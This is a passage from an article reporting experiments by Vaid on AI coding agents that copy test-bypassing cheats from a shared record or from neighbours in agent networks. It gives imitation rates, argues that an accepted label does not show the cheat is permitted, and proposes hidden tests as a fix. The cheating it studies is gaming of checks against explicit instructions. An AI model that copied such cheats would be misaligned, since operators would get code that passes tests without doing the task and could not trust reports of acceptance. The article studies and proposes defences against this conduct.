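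Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Imitation fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and the cheater had been penalised. In another experiment, a separate copy reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats went on to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were planted as honest agents. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. In networks where they posted warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But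 none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

The agents' contexts seem to have carried the habit. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of those that had seen no cheat on the first problem, 32% cheated on the new one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%.

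### What an accepted cheat is evidence of

In defence of the imitators, an accepted cheat shows that the check lets such code through, while honest solutions fail. An agent might reasonably infer that the people in charge care about passing the tests and don't enforce the rule, much as a new employee learns from colleagues which regulations people in the office ignore.

Several results fit this explanation. One accepted cheat had most of the effect of three, as expected if a single example is enough to show agents how the check works. A message from the cheater recommending the method made no difference, so the agents were not simply giving in to a persuasive teammate. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. In their written reasoning, agents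 often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat.

But knowing what a check lets through is different from knowing what is allowed. The check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, whatever the operator thought of it. For a cheat that passed,

P(accepted | cheating is allowed) = P(accepted | cheating is forbidden) = 1.

By Bayes' rule, an agent that understands the check should not change its view of whether cheating is allowed when it sees the label, just as someone who forces open a ticket barrier should not conclude that travel is free. The instructions also left little room for doubt, since they forbade the cheat and set out what to do if the task was impossible.

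Two thirds of the agents copied the cheat even though the audit line stated that it had been found out and punished. If they had been inferring permission, that line should have stopped nearly all of them. Vaid offers a second explanation, that the agents got a method from the record. Models readily reuse solutions that appear in their context, and the cheat was the only code in view that passed every test. Among agents working alone, even a working cheat with no author raised the rate of cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. On this explanation, the agents would be imitating the code without judging what the rules permit, which would also explain why rejected cheats spread.

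The method cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same code spread much more when it was labeled "accepted". The label also made warnings less effective. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule against bypassing it, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". The rule was the same in both cases, so the agents gave the check's approval authority it did not have.

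Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A cheat written for the visible tests would then usually fail, so acceptance would be better evidence that a teammate had done the work honestly.
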